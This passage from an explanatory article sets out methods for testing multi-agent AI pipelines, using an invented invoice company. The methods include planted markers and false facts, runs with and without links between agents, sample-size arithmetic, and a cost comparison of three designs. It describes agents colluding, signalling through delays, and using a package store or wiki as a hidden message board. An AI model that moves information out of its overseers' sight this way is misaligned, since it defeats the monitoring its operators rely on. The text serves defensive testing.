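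A better test gives an agent a job it can't finish and puts the missing fact where it shouldn't be able to look. Suppose a reader in cell 3 has a large token budget and an invoice with an illegible total, but no permitted way to find the amount. The only copy of the total, an invented $7,318.46, is in cell 7. A well-behaved reader reports that it can't read the amount. If it reports $7,318.46, it almost certainly got the number from cell 7.

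Markers and planted facts can reveal copied information, but they won't reveal every signal. For example, two agents could influence each other through delays without sharing any text. The company can look for this by running one agent on the same invoices twice, with the other agent switched on and then off, and checking whether the first agent's decisions change.

OpenAI plans to test its controls regularly with automated probes and tripwires. The invoice company should repeat its tests after every change to a model, tool or permission. It should also plant a marker in an agent, shut that agent down, and search for the marker in its replacement. This would catch a board like the wiki, where agents read what earlier agents had left.

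Someone also has to act on the result. On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff traced a security alert to agents using the package store as a message board, and advised that the test didn't need to stop. The company should decide in advance to stop both cells when an unexplained marker appears, and to keep them stopped until someone finds out how it got there.

### Comparing runs with and without a link

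Once the company knows which links exist, it needs to find out which ones cause harm. Yang and colleagues recommend running the system with and without the link in question, the same kind of comparison as in the earlier test of the matcher and checker. If the failure is just as common without the link, the link did not contribute to it. If the failure becomes rarer, the link was making it more likely, and if it disappears, it depended on the link.

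Suppose a false claim causes 36 wrong payments in 300 runs when a reader can message the payer directly, and 6 in 300 when it can't. The direct link accounts for about 30 of the 36, and the company has to look for another route to explain the other 6. If removing the link had still left 36 wrong payments, it would have taken information from the payer without improving safety.

Everything else has to stay the same, including the model version, the settings, the starting data and the rule for judging success. Deleting a link can change how many turns an agent gets. The company can avoid this by keeping the link and replacing its messages with blank ones.

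Some failures, such as collusion, require more than one agent. For these, Yang and colleagues recommend keeping all the agents and changing only the relationship under study. *Colosseum* did this when it compared teams with and without a private channel.

Most published tests don't make these comparisons. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Twenty-one studied failures that could also happen to a single agent, but only six of those ran a single agent for comparison. Thirty-six, including some of the same works, studied failures that need several agents, but only 12 of those varied the relevant relationship between the agents. Complete logs don't replace these comparisons, because they can show the same claim in three agents without showing which agent got it from which.

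Thirteen of the works reported an "attack success rate", but they counted different events, so a rate of 60% in one may not be comparable to 60% in another. All but two kept the same agents throughout each run, so they provide little evidence about what happens when new agents join, as they did in July. Yang and colleagues also found less direct testing of recovery than of prevention. A company therefore has to test designs on its own work instead of choosing one by comparing published rates, especially since no topology was safest in every setting.

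### Testing for both risks

A fair test counts both the harm and the useful objections that get through, because counting only the harm favors the design with the fewest links between agents.

For the first count, the tester plants a false claim in one agent, such as a record that goods have arrived when they haven't. The test should count the wrong payments that result, not the number of agents that repeat the claim.

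For the second count, the tester creates invoices that the company shouldn't pay and gives one agent a correct reason to object to each, such as the reader's doubt about the smudged number. The tester then runs the same invoices without the objections. If the pipeline stops 90% of the invoices with the objection and 30% without it, the objection changed the outcome in a net 60% of cases.

Both kinds of test should start from different agents and at different stages of the work. The tester also needs to mix in good invoices, so that a payer can't score well by holding every invoice.

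### How many runs are enough

Suppose the company plants a false claim in 100 runs and none leads to a wrong payment. This doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If each run has a chance p of failing, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true failure rate is 3%, 100 runs will still all be clean about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). If it is 1%, 300 runs will all be clean about as often (0.99³⁰⁰). Statisticians usually treat 5% as the cutoff, so after n runs without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

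If the company faces ten false claims a year, each worth $12,400, a 3% rate would cost it $3,720 a year and a 1% rate would cost $1,240. The extra runs are cheap, since 300 runs at 50,000 tokens each and $3 per million tokens cost $45.

Writing 30 cases and running each ten times takes much less work than writing 300 different cases, but it provides weaker evidence, because a pipeline that handles an invoice correctly once will probably do so again. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same invoice, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 55 independent ones (300 / 5.5), and the true failure rate could be as high as about 5.5%. The rule also assumes that the test cases resemble real ones, and an attacker who studies the pipeline may find a case unlike any in the test set.

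### Choosing among three designs

Suppose the company tests three designs, each with 300 false claims and 300 correct objections. In the open design, every agent reads every message in free text. The grouped design splits the agents into two groups, uses fixed fields instead of free text, and sends the readers' doubts straight to the checker. The closed design has the same groups but sends only results. The numbers below are invented.

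| Design | False claims that led to a wrong payment | Bad invoices stopped when one agent had a correct objection |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 36 of 300 (12%) | 285 of 300 (95%) |
| Grouped | 6 of 300 (2%) | 270 of 300 (90%) |
| Closed | 0 of 300 (under about 1%) | 90 of 300 (30%) |

The closed design looks best in a security test but does worst on objections. With this design the checker achieves 30%, the same as it achieves without help, so the objections made no difference.

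To choose, the company has to put a price on each kind of error. If it expects F false claims a year and B bad invoices that one of its agents could correctly object to, its expected loss is

F × (share of false claims that succeed) × (cost of each) + B × (share of bad invoices not stopped) × (cost of each)

Let F and B both be ten, and let each bad invoice that gets through cost $12,400. The table shows how the yearly loss changes with the cost of a successful false claim. The ranges for the closed design cover true failure rates from zero to 1%.

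| Cost of each successful false claim | Open | Grouped | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $8,600 | $12,800 | $86,800–$87,000 |
| $12,400 | $21,100 | $14,900 | $86,800–$88,000 |
| $136,400 | $169,900 | $39,700 | $86,800–$100,400 |
| $830,800 | $1,003,200 | $178,600 | $86,800–$169,900 |

The open design is cheapest when a successful false claim costs less than $6,200, as it might if suppliers usually return the money. Above that, the grouped design is cheapest up to a limit somewhere between $372,000 and $744,000. The range for that limit is wide because 300 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of either zero or 1%.

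Some other comparisons are also close. At $12,400, the grouped design appears to save $6,200 a year compared with the open one, but with 300 runs of each, the margin of error is about $7,200. The company would need about 400 runs of each to be reasonably sure that the grouped design was better. At $830,800, the closed design's advantage is also uncertain, because 6 failures in 300 runs could come from a true rate between about 0.7% and 4.3%.

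The two largest costs in the table are the daily spending limits for one cell and for a single pipeline. If a false claim could use up a single pipeline's daily limit, the company might have to choose the closed design and miss most duplicates. With separate cells, the same claim could cost at most $136,400 in a day, and the grouped design would be clearly better. Limiting how much one error can cost therefore lets the company share more information between its agents.
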